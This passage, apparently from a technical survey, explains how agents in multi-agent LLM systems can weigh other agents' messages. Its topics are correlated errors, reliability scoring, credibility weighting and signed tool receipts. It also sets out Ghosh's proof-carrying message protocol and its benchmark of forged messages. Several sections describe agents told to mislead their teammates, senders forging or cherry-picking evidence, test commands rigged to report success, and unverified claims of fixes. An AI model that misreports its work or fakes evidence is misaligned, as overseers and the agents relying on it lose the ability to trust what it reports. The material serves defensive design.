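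Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of sentences, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

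k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so adding any number of similar models wouldn't provide a third independent vote.

The majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. In a simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Equally accurate models voting independently would almost never all agree on a wrong verdict.

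These numbers probably overstate the problem for plain facts. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings that the models share. Still, the panel was worth only about 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentence pairs, by up to 6.5 points. But Kohli used the reference answers to identify the best model, and a receiver would need a record of past accuracy to do the same. Giving more weight to accurate models, together with a more elaborate statistical method, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

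*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but less accurate models can also outvote a better one without sharing a misconception. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though a receiver would have to know which one to believe.

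*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that no method of choosing among answers can succeed when every model is wrong. Estimates of how often this happened, based on the correlation between pairs of models, were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Every model failed on some science questions when the models had to write their own answers, but this almost never happened when the same questions were multiple choice, where some model usually picks the right option.

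Models can also agree on a reading that people reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labeled what students were getting wrong in 100 excerpts from math tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement was about 0.77 with one another but between 0.52 and 0.60 with the labels human experts had settled on.

### Choosing a second agent

A common remedy is to use a second agent from a different company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps, using 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used probes on each model's internal state to determine which true and false claims it accepted, then counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

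Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models come from the same family poorly predicts how many errors they share.

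This follows from the formula for two agents. Correlation affects only the second term, and a less similar partner that makes more mistakes can raise the first. Suppose the receiver's first agent is wrong on 20% of claims. If its partner is also wrong on 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the two are wrong on 10.7% of the claims they agree on. With a partner that is wrong on only 10%, that figure falls to 7.6%, even if the correlation is 0.36. A designer should therefore measure both a candidate's accuracy and how strongly its errors correlate with the first agent's, using material similar to the real messages.

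### Bounding shared errors without knowing the answers

Measuring overlap normally requires a set of claims with known answers, which a receiver without a reference doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "costs were above 65 million dollars" and "costs were 65 million dollars or less". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. Two agents judge each claim without seeing each other's verdicts.

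An agent that accepts the false claim may also accept the true one, a contradiction anyone can see. Or it may reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip is consistent, and someone who doesn't know the costs can't distinguish it from a correct verdict.

If both agents accept both claims in a pair, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore the minimum rate of shared errors. The maximum is the share of pairs with at least one claim that both agents accept, because any such claim could be false.

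Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of claims, both agents accept both claims in 6, share exactly one accepted claim in 84, and share none in 10. The rate of shared error is then between 6% and 90%. If 4 of the 84 shared claims are false, the true rate is 10%, but we can't determine that from the verdicts, because swapping which claim is true in any of the 84 pairs would change the number of shared errors without changing any verdict. So no calculation from these verdicts can narrow the range without an added assumption, such as independent errors.

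In practice, the maximum is nearly useless. For the models' ordinary yes/no outputs, its median across four datasets ranged from 71% to 94%, while the actual rate ranged from 2% to 33%. The minimum is more informative, but how many errors it detects depends on the kind of agent. It detected 71–98% of the shared errors in those outputs, largely because the models tended to answer "yes" and so often accepted both claims. With this tendency corrected, it detected 30–78%.

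After that correction, 8–37% of what two models both accepted was false on three of the datasets. Contradictions alone could prove only 2–11% of it false.

The minimum is lowest for agents that rarely contradict themselves, which designers would prefer. Probes trained on both claims of each pair gave consistent verdicts, and the minimum accounted for only 5–39% of their shared errors on the same three datasets. A minimum near zero can therefore mean either that two agents share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent.

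The test also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. "Costs rose" and "costs fell" are both false if costs stayed the same, so two agents could rightly reject both. Badly worded opposites can also both be true, so accepting both is not an error and the supposed minimum may be too high.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal states of both models to find which of the claims they agreed on were false. It ranked false agreements above true ones with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data and about 0.64 on new datasets. A version that used only the better model's states did slightly better. Probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on the familiar data, so comparing the models added nothing beyond what a more accurate judgment of each claim already provided.

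## Learning which senders are reliable

A majority vote gives reliable and unreliable senders equal weight. A receiver that hears from the same senders repeatedly can instead track how often each has been right and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

### From a record to an estimate

The receiver starts by counting each sender's right and wrong messages. Dividing the right ones by the total works badly at first, because a sender that has been right three times out of three would score 100%. The usual remedy is to give every sender a few imaginary results to begin with. With one imaginary right message and one imaginary wrong one, a sender that has been right k times out of m gets an estimated accuracy of

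(k + 1) / (m + 2).

A new sender starts with an estimated accuracy of 50%. A sender with three right messages out of three gets 80%, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 79%. Statisticians describe this as updating a beta distribution, a curve over all possible accuracies that narrows as results come in. The curve is set by two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. Each right message adds 1 to α, each wrong one adds 1 to β, and the estimate is the curve's average, α/(α + β). A designer who expects most senders to be good could start with α at 8 and β at 2.

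### From an estimate to a weight

Suppose two senders, right 80% and 70% of the time, say a claim is true, and a third, right 90% of the time, says it is false. Assume their errors are independent and the claim was equally likely to be true or false before they reported. The chance of getting these three reports is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 if it is false, so the claim has a 51% chance of being true.

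Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote in which a sender with accuracy p has the weight

log(p / (1 − p)).

The three weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 2.20, so the first two senders together outweigh the third, 2.23 to 2.20. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. A sender that is right half the time gets zero weight, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its "true" counts as evidence for "false".

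The near tie depends on how correlated the pair's errors are and on the number of possible answers. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.014, the 90% sender is more likely to be right, and at 0.25 the pair's claim has only a 39% chance of being true. With five possible answers, and wrong reports spread evenly over the four false ones, the evidence would favor the pair's answer over the third sender's by about four to one.

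In practice the receiver can only estimate p. Berend and Kontorovich show that the best weight for a sender that has been right k times out of m is then log((α + k)/(β + m − k)), if the starting counts α and β describe the senders well. For a sender that has been right three times out of three, this gives 1.39. The raw record would give an infinite weight, so one lucky newcomer could overrule everyone else. In simulations with five voters of random accuracy, weights based on raw records needed about 60 past results per voter to beat a cruder rule that used p − ½. The weights from Berend and Kontorovich's formula beat both throughout, though the simulation drew the voters' accuracies from exactly the distribution that the starting counts assumed.

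### Who marks the record

Sometimes events settle whether a message was right, as when the final invoice arrives or the code passes its tests. Otherwise the receiver may have to mark past messages itself, and it makes mistakes. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a formula for the effect. If the receiver judges correctly with probability r, a sender with accuracy p appears to be right with probability

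rp + (1 − r)(1 − p).

If a receiver is right 80% of the time and judges senders by how often they agree with it, a sender with 90% accuracy will appear to have 74% accuracy, and its weight will drop from 2.20 to 1.05. A receiver that knows its own accuracy can recover the sender's true accuracy: (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. But this formula assumes that their errors are independent, so a receiver will overrate a sender that shares its mistakes.

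The trust records that He and colleagues build have a similar weakness. Each record adds up an agent's message scores from A-Trust, so it includes any systematic error in those scores.

### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Senders' reliability can be estimated from their reports even when nobody knows the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene did this in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records. Their method starts with a guess at each true answer, often the majority's answer. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's answers with those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the same steps with language models or prompts as the raters. The result can depend on the first guess, because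 the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

With three senders and yes/no claims, a direct calculation can replace the repeated guessing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Fast and Three-rious*, which deals with labeling training data when no correct labels exist. Rescale each accuracy to a = 2p − 1, so that a perfect sender has 1 and a coin flip has 0. Two senders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate g satisfies

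2g − 1 = a₁a₂.

Two senders give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three senders give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first sender is

a₁ = √[(2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)].

Suppose half the claims are true, and the first and second senders agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The rescaled agreement rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the second and third senders. The receiver can therefore work out that the senders' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% without knowing whether any particular claim is true.

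Senders with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as senders with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so the receiver has to assume that the senders are mostly better than chance. It also needs many claims to estimate their accuracies reliably. If the second and third senders agreed on 57 of 100 claims instead of the expected 62, which could easily happen by chance, the first sender's estimated accuracy would be 102%.

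The simple formula also assumes that a sender is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. Two senders that answer "yes" to everything always agree, which makes them look perfect. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by using covariance, which measures whether two senders' answers vary together. A sender that always answers "yes" has zero covariance with every other sender, so agreement doesn't raise its estimated accuracy.

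### What shared errors do to the estimate

The most demanding assumption is that the senders' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose the second and third of the same three senders share enough mistakes to agree on 80% of claims instead of 62%, while their true accuracies stay the same. The formula now estimates the first sender's accuracy at 75%, the second's at 97% and the third's at 82%, ranking the best sender last. Weights based on these estimates would be worse than a plain majority vote, because they would favor the pair even more.

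With four or more senders, the receiver can repeat the calculation for every group of three. Estimates that differ by more than chance would suggest that some senders share errors, and *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) presents a method for finding those senders. The comparison fails if all the senders share the same mistaken beliefs. Suppose that their shared beliefs are wrong on 10% of claims and that each sender reports them faithfully 90% of the time. Every group of three then gives an estimated accuracy of 90%, which is how often each sender's reports match the shared beliefs. The senders' real accuracy is 82%.

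Parisi and colleagues also analyze a cartel, a group of senders that all push the same false answers. The cartel adds a second pattern to the table of covariances. If the cartel is small, the honest senders' pattern remains stronger and the method still gives them most of the weight, but a large enough cartel would produce the stronger pattern.

When Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's method to the panel of nine correlated models, it scored 70.7% on one set of sentence pairs, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Its largest gain over majority vote across four datasets was 0.8 points. Even when the weights were based on known answers, they added only 0.2 points on the first set. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) and *FUSE* (2026) both report that their methods, which also need no known answers, do better than Dawid and Skene's on language models.

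### Reading the history instead of counting

A language model could also use its peers' past answers to judge how reliable each peer is. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They first gave small models a question, the answers of two peers, and five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. They trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

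The researchers tested whether the models had learned to use the history by swapping the peers' roles in the final round, so that the previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. With the peers' reasoning visible, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on math questions and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding questions, because it was evaluating the current answers and mostly ignoring the history. In another test, both peers were wrong in the final round, and its accuracy fell to 48.7% on math and 32.4% on coding.

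Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) makes the model use the history by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of its peers. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the earlier rounds. In one version, the model must also name the most trustworthy peer in the first stage, and training rewards it for naming the right one. Adding that reward without separating the stages lowered accuracy on math from 73.0% to 62.2% when the peers gave only answers. The model had learned to pick out the reliable peer from clues in the current round.

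The histories contain past questions and each peer's answers but don't mark which answers were right, so the model has to grade the peers from its own knowledge. In one example, four peers say when spring begins in the United States, and a model that knows it begins around March 21 can tell that only George is right. Correct answers are used only to compute the training reward, and the larger models had no such training. But the pattern is very clear because the same peer is reliable in every round. In the adversarial tests, that peer is always right and the other three are always wrong.

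Real senders are harder to tell apart. Over five independent claims, a sender that is 90% accurate has a strictly better record than one that is 80% accurate only 49% of the time, and a worse record 17% of the time. Difficult questions also make grading harder. On graduate science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer 92.5% of the time, but Qwen 3-8B did so only 40–42% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

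In the adversarial tests with general exam questions and visible reasoning, ECL raised the small Qwen 3-4B to 90.0%, from 78.9% when it saw its peers' answers without any history. The larger Qwen 3-30B scored 81.1% without history. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90% to 100% on GPQA, but the test sets were small (90 exam questions and 40 from GPQA), so this was a difference of four questions. When the peers were four ordinary models trying to answer correctly, gains were smaller and less consistent. GPT-5.2 gained one exam question when it saw only answers, and Gemini 3 Pro lost two on GPQA.

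A model that learns to trust a peer also becomes more vulnerable to that peer. The table gives the percentage of GPQA questions answered correctly in the adversarial tests, with only the peers' final answers visible:

| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | ECL | ECL, trusted peer turns wrong | ECL, all peers wrong | No history, all peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
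| GPT-5-mini | 82.5 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained the most from the history but also lost the most when the trusted peer changed. GPT-5-mini lost much less, but the history hadn't helped it here. When all peers were wrong, giving the second stage the model's own independent answer raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35% to 55%, still far below the 90% it scored alone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes in reliability remain a problem.

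### Credibility scores in working systems

Other systems keep a numerical score for each agent. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) start every agent at 0.5 and update the score after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + ηcr).

Here r is the rating of the team's final answer, from −1 to 1, c is the agent's share of the contribution to that answer, and η is the learning rate. When the agents exchange messages, a judging model supplies both r and c. Since each change is a fraction of the current score, an agent with a low score recovers slowly.

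The researchers tested teams of five small models in which three had instructions to mislead the others. They report gains of 6 to 30 percentage points on every benchmark with every model, but their own results range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51. When the agents didn't communicate, which better isolates the effect of the weights, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points on math and exam questions. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, weighting the agents was less accurate than a simple majority vote. The three misleading agents could have outvoted the other two, but they occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion.

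The scores depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini as the judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B cut the best team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that a judge good enough to keep the scores accurate might do better by answering the questions itself.

In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) replace the judge with software that selects which of two conflicting claims to keep in a memory shared by several agents. The software scores each claim by averaging its recency, the strength of its evidence and the sender's past accuracy. It does not use the sender's stated confidence. Only outcomes settled outside the system change a sender's accuracy record. If the two claims score within 0.05 of each other, the software keeps both.

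On a synthetic benchmark, the software decided 57.7% of conflicts and got 69.2% of those right. With every sender's record fixed at a neutral 0.5, it decided only 32.6% and got 63.2% of those right, so the records helped a good deal. But the benchmark's designers had built in senders of differing reliability. On real rumors from social media, choosing by the sender's record alone was right 15.5% of the time, while keeping the newest claim was right 16.0% of the time.

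### When the record stops applying

A long record makes an estimate precise but slow to change. Suppose a sender has been right on 90 of 100 messages, then its owner replaces the underlying model and its accuracy drops to 50%. After 20 more messages, 10 of them wrong, the beta estimate of its accuracy is still 83%.

Giving old results less weight speeds this up. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents update their trust with a moving average, which mixes the old score with the latest evidence. If each new message counts for 10% of the score, the estimate in the example would fall to about 55% after 20 messages. However, this also makes the score noisier. The score of a sender that stays 90% reliable would typically vary by about 7 points either way.

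*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts bad results more heavily than good ones, to catch agents that behave well until they have earned trust. For example, suppose a sender has α = 20 and β = 1, and each bad result adds 10 to β instead of 1 (the 10 is invented for this example). One bad result lowers the sender's trust from 95% to 65%, and it then needs 200 good results to return to 95%, compared with 20 under the ordinary update.

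That makes the score a sensitive alarm, but it no longer estimates accuracy. With the same factor, a sender that is right 80% of the time would settle at a score of about 29%, just under Li and colleagues' example threshold of 30% for cutting an agent off. A receiver that put 29% into the log-odds formula would treat this fairly good sender's reports as evidence against what they say. The problem is smaller in the setting DynaTrust was built for, where the results are "safe" or "unsafe" and an honest agent should rarely be unsafe.

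If the receiver learns that a sender has changed, it can react at once. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes discarding the old evidence and running fresh tests when a new model is placed behind the same agent name. The receiver can detect an unannounced change only from the sender's results, and if it has stopped using that sender, it gets no new results unless it checks some of the sender's messages.

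Reliability also varies by task. A sender that reads accounts well may be poor at judging clearance records, so Jlassi and colleagues keep a separate record for each domain and start each one at 0.5. This makes each record shorter. For high-stakes decisions, their design uses a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which is 83% for a sender that was right 90 times out of 100 but only 60% for one that was right 9 times out of 10. Someone also has to draw the boundaries between domains, and a sender's record on easy questions is weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones in the same domain.

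A sender with a bad record can return under a new name. Starting newcomers at a reliability of 0.5 limits the damage in a log-odds vote, because their weight is zero until they have results. DynaTrust instead starts agents at full trust. It replaces an agent it has cut off with a copy that has a clean record and none of the old memory. This works if the fault was in the memory, but if it was in the underlying model, the copy has the same fault and full trust again.

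Methods that rely on agreement alone are more vulnerable to newly registered names. One operator can register many senders that all give the same false answers, and if they outnumber the honest ones, the method will rate them as the most reliable.

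## Evidence and verification status attached to the message

A receiving agent can't judge a new sender by its past accuracy, and even a sender that is right 90% of the time gets one message in ten wrong. The sender can make each message easier to judge by attaching evidence that the receiver can check, such as the line it read in a set of accounts, the log of the tool call that fetched those accounts, or the record of a test run.

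This evidence is most useful when something other than the sender produced it. Suppose a sender reports costs of $68 million and quotes a line from the accounts. If the quoted line gives $60 million, the receiver can detect the error by comparing the two figures. But if the sender made up the line to match its claim, the receiver has to open the accounts to find the error.

A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and whether anyone verified it. PROV, a web standard for recording provenance, can express that an agent used a file and generated a claim from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that PROV can't directly express that the file supports or contradicts the claim, because that depends on comparing their contents. A complete record could therefore trace the 68 back to accounts that give 60 without recording the contradiction. *Stored Is Not Supported*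 (2026) treats four questions separately: whether a claim is in the system's memory, who wrote it (the only one a signature answers), whether the evidence supports it, and whether it is true.

### When the only evidence is the word "passed"

Agents that maintain software often announce that they fixed a fault and that the fix passed its check. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) rechecked such announcements on a platform with 19 agents. Its coordinator had announced 18 distinct fixes or checks, and for ten of them Lei and Lei could look for the change in the code.

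The protective code was found in the named file for six of the ten announcements. Eight of the announcements gave enough detail for a stranger to recheck them, but all four failures were among those eight, so detail alone did not make a claim reliable.

None of the four failures shows that a fix was missing. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in one it was in a file of the same name outside the directories searched. Lei and Lei classify the fourth verdict as not reproducible, because the code exists in the area they searched. Another of their tests seems to have the order backwards, since it passes a fix only if the file changed at or after the announcement, and so fails a fix that someone made first and announced afterwards.

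The audit is also very small, and it looked for code without testing whether the code worked. Lei and Lei run the platform's coordinating account and describe it as operated by the human author, so it is unclear how far the announcements were a language model's own statements. Still, their search would have been easier if the announcements had included more than a file name. A hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) and a record of the test run would have let a program do the comparison.

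### Claims that state their type

What evidence would settle a claim depends on what kind of claim it is. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a message format in which the sender labels each claim as one of four types, adapted from classical Indian philosophy. The examples here are invented:

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "Costs were 60 million dollars" | Fetch the source record and compare the field |
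| Inference | "Profit will fall next month" | Replay the steps from the stated premises |
| Analogy | "This resembles the 2023 price shock" | Recompute the similarity to the earlier case |
| Citation | "The auditor called the figures final" | Fetch the source and check the quoted text |

Each check ends in "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Ordinary code can check measurements and citations. Inferences and analogies may need a language model, which can give a different verdict each time. When a model does the check, the format preserves its inputs and verdict so that an auditor can rerun the check.

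In Kadaboina's protocol, a citation includes the exact excerpt and a hash of the source. The receiver must reject the claim if a fresh copy of the source has a different hash. This catches tampering, but it also rejects an accurate quotation if anything else on the page has changed. An exact match shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the claim. For example, the excerpt "Costs excluding the closed plant were 60 million" doesn't support the claim "costs were 60 million". The format also doesn't stop a sender from inventing a source at a web address it controls, as Kadaboina acknowledges. Kadaboina says the paper's experiment, which tested panels of AI reviewers on code, does not validate the protocol.

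Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, uses claim types to score a whole report. Each claim has a weight that depends on its evidence, close to 1 for a direct tool result and lower for an inference. A judging model sorts the claims into supported, unsupported, contradicted and complementary, meaning valid additions that conflict with nothing. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of these groups,

score = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K),

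where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for contradictions. The paper states that replacing a supported tool result with a supported inference always lowers the score. This is wrong when the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted claims, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal. A report made up entirely of inferences would score a perfect 1 if the judge accepted them all. In a test with 50 examples, scores with these weights were indistinguishable from scores with equal weights.

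### Receipts for tool calls

A type label is still an unverified claim by the sender. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) backs it with evidence from the runtime, the software that runs the model's tool calls. For each call, the runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results, some key facts, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access.

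The model then tags each statement in its answer as, for example, a tool result, an inference, information from an outside source or a claim that something is absent. A program compares the statements with the receipts. If an email search returned three messages from Alice, then "five emails from Alice" and "no emails from Alice" both contradict the receipt. For the inference "Alice seems worried", the program can confirm only that the emails exist.

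Basu tested the system on 1,200 scenarios with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, and 82.3% of inferences presented as fact, and it raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios. Catching those inferences depends partly on the model tagging its own statements accurately. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average only 87%. It is also odd that the system missed any invented calls, since a simple lookup should catch a reference to a receipt that doesn't exist.

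Answers that the system marked "fully verified" were right 98.7% of the time, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data. Answers with no tool evidence were still right 71.2% of the time, so a lack of tool evidence is far from proof of an error.

These receipts don't suit a receiver in another organization, because the same secret key makes and checks the signature, so any receiver that could check a receipt could also forge one. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that the agent called signs the receipt with a private key, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. However, the service encrypts the contents for the agent's owner, and this works only with services that agree to take part.

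### Proof-Carrying Messages, step by step

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol that gives the receiving agent evidence it can check on the spot. In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order and that the refund tests passed. The exchange works as follows:

1. A separate recording service allows or blocks each of A's tool calls and records it. For calls that matter, another program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the service directly. If A runs a tool itself, the service marks the result as A's own report.
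2. The service adds each record to a log that A can't write to. It hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and signs that last hash. Changing any record would change the last hash.
3. A writes its message and attaches the records behind each claim. Each record comes with the few other hashes that B needs to recompute the last one. A log of a million records needs only about 20.
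4. The service signs the whole message in A's name and adds the time and a one-time code. B can then detect any later change and refuse a second copy.
5. B checks the signatures and hashes against the service's public key, without contacting A or the service. It also confirms that the records come from A's own session.

B then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is **proven** if a record that A didn't write establishes exactly what A claims. It is **unproven** if A supplied no evidence or only its own report, or if the record shows less than A claims, such as only an attempt to connect to a website. It has **failed** if the evidence doesn't pass verification, if the records contradict the claim or don't contain the event, or if the claim breaks the protocol's rules. One failed claim is enough for B to reject the message. If no claim failed but at least one is unproven,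 B may treat the message as A's own report.

Much of the difficulty is in matching records to claims. A test command can end with an instruction that makes it report success whatever happens, so PCM rejects any claim about such a command, even if the command ran. Agents also name their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval as if it were for a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: Alice's approval, the request she answered, and the call it was about.

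The current version of PCM handles only four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file with certain contents. None of these covers a figure in the accounts, so PCM could prove that the sender connected to the site hosting the accounts, but not that it read the figure 60 there.

### The benchmark of 712 false messages

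Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real runs of the software, of which 712 were false. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Ghosh also modeled six existing protocols from their specifications, and each model accepted between 504 and 712 of the false messages. Most of these protocols check who sent a message or who authorized a purchase, but don't link claims about a test, website or file to a record of what happened.

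All ten accepted messages cited genuine records that had gone out of date. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten.

PCM accepted all ten messages in the benchmark that carried outdated test results. The resulting rate of 1.4% (10 of 712) depends on the mix of messages Ghosh chose. In a project where the code changes every hour, outdated test results could be far more common than forged ones.

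Ghosh built both the protocol and the benchmark, and used the benchmark to improve the protocol. On the first version of the benchmark, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including 13 that did not involve outdated evidence. For example, it accepted a request for a $50 refund that cited Alice's approval of a $5 one. Ghosh fixed those faults, added 47 messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again, so the final result comes largely from messages Ghosh had already used to improve the system.

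PCM met two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. Every claim that rested only on the agent's own report was left unproven, and two separately written programs for checking messages agreed on all 926 messages. PCM missed the target of accepting no false messages, and it proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%) when the target was 99%. It rejected the other two honest claims because the agent had reached a website that returned "page not found", which the log recorded as an error.

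### What a genuine record leaves open

PCM accepts outdated evidence because the sender chooses which records to attach. One record can show that the tests passed, but only a complete log can show that they didn't fail afterwards. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) therefore checks only the events a claim cites to confirm that an agent used a tool, but searches all recorded calls to confirm that it didn't. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) also requires evidence to come from a set that the sender committed to in advance, so that omissions are visible. The available evidence then sometimes supports no conclusion.

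A PCM receiver can reduce the problem by rejecting evidence older than a set age. For a file, it can compare the hash in the record with the hash of its own copy, which rules out a later change. Ghosh has also designed two stronger remedies that were not part of the test. In one, the sender attaches every record from the cited event until it sends the message. The records are linked so that the sender can't leave any out, and each takes up about one kilobyte. In the other, the executor tests a fresh copy of a named version of the code and records the version's identifier, which the receiver compares with that of the version it is about to use.

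The receiver must also trust the recording service. Anyone who obtains its signing key can forge records, approvals and whole messages. If the executor logs a web request under the name of a command-line tool by mistake, that request can be accepted as evidence that tests passed. The argument for accepting this dependence is that the service has a few fixed jobs and runs outside the language model, whereas any web page or email the model reads may mislead it.

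Even a current and accurate record shows only that an event happened. A verified test run shows that the command finished without an error, but the tests may never have run the refund code. Likewise, a log can show that an agent opened the accounts for March and April, but the claim that a supply problem caused costs to rise between those months needs separate evidence.

### How the word "unverified" disappears

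Evidence and status labels are useful only if they reach the receiver, and other agents often rewrite a message on the way. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested whether one label survives this rewriting. An agent claimed that an action was authorized and marked the claim "(UNVERIFIED)". Other models then summarized the message or compressed it into a memory note. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged whether the result still showed that the claim was unverified.

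One annotator judged that 10% of 60 summaries had lost the status completely, and the other judged that 13% had. Almost all of these came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five summarizers, which lost the status in 5 to 7 of its 12 summaries. Three models never did. The status was lost much more often in memory notes, with rates from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, over 50 notes per model. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the three models that never lost the status in summaries, so the task matters as well as the model. All of these models are small and old, and current ones may do better.

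The word "UNVERIFIED" was missing from 60–100% of each model's memory notes, but a program that searched for it would have overstated the loss, because some notes kept its meaning in other words, such as "Planner-Agent asserts it, but this has not been verified". One rewritten message kept a caveat but made it unclear. It ended "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The caveat follows a flat statement that the action is authorized, and a reader can't tell what it refers to. Other summaries kept the source, as in "per planner's authorization", but left out that nobody had checked it.

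Putting the status in its own field doesn't protect it if a model rewrites the field. Hu gave two summarizers 40 messages in each of three formats: ordinary prose, JSON (a common format with named fields) and bracketed tags. The table shows how often the status survived and stayed attached to the claim, with a range where the annotators differed.

| Summarizer | Prose | JSON field | Bracketed tags |
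|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–25% | 85–88% | 35–42% |

The best format for one model was the worst or nearly the worst for the other, so a team would have to test its own summarizer. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in at most a quarter of the prose messages here, although none of its 12 summaries in the first test had lost the status completely. The low loss rates for summaries may therefore not hold for other material.

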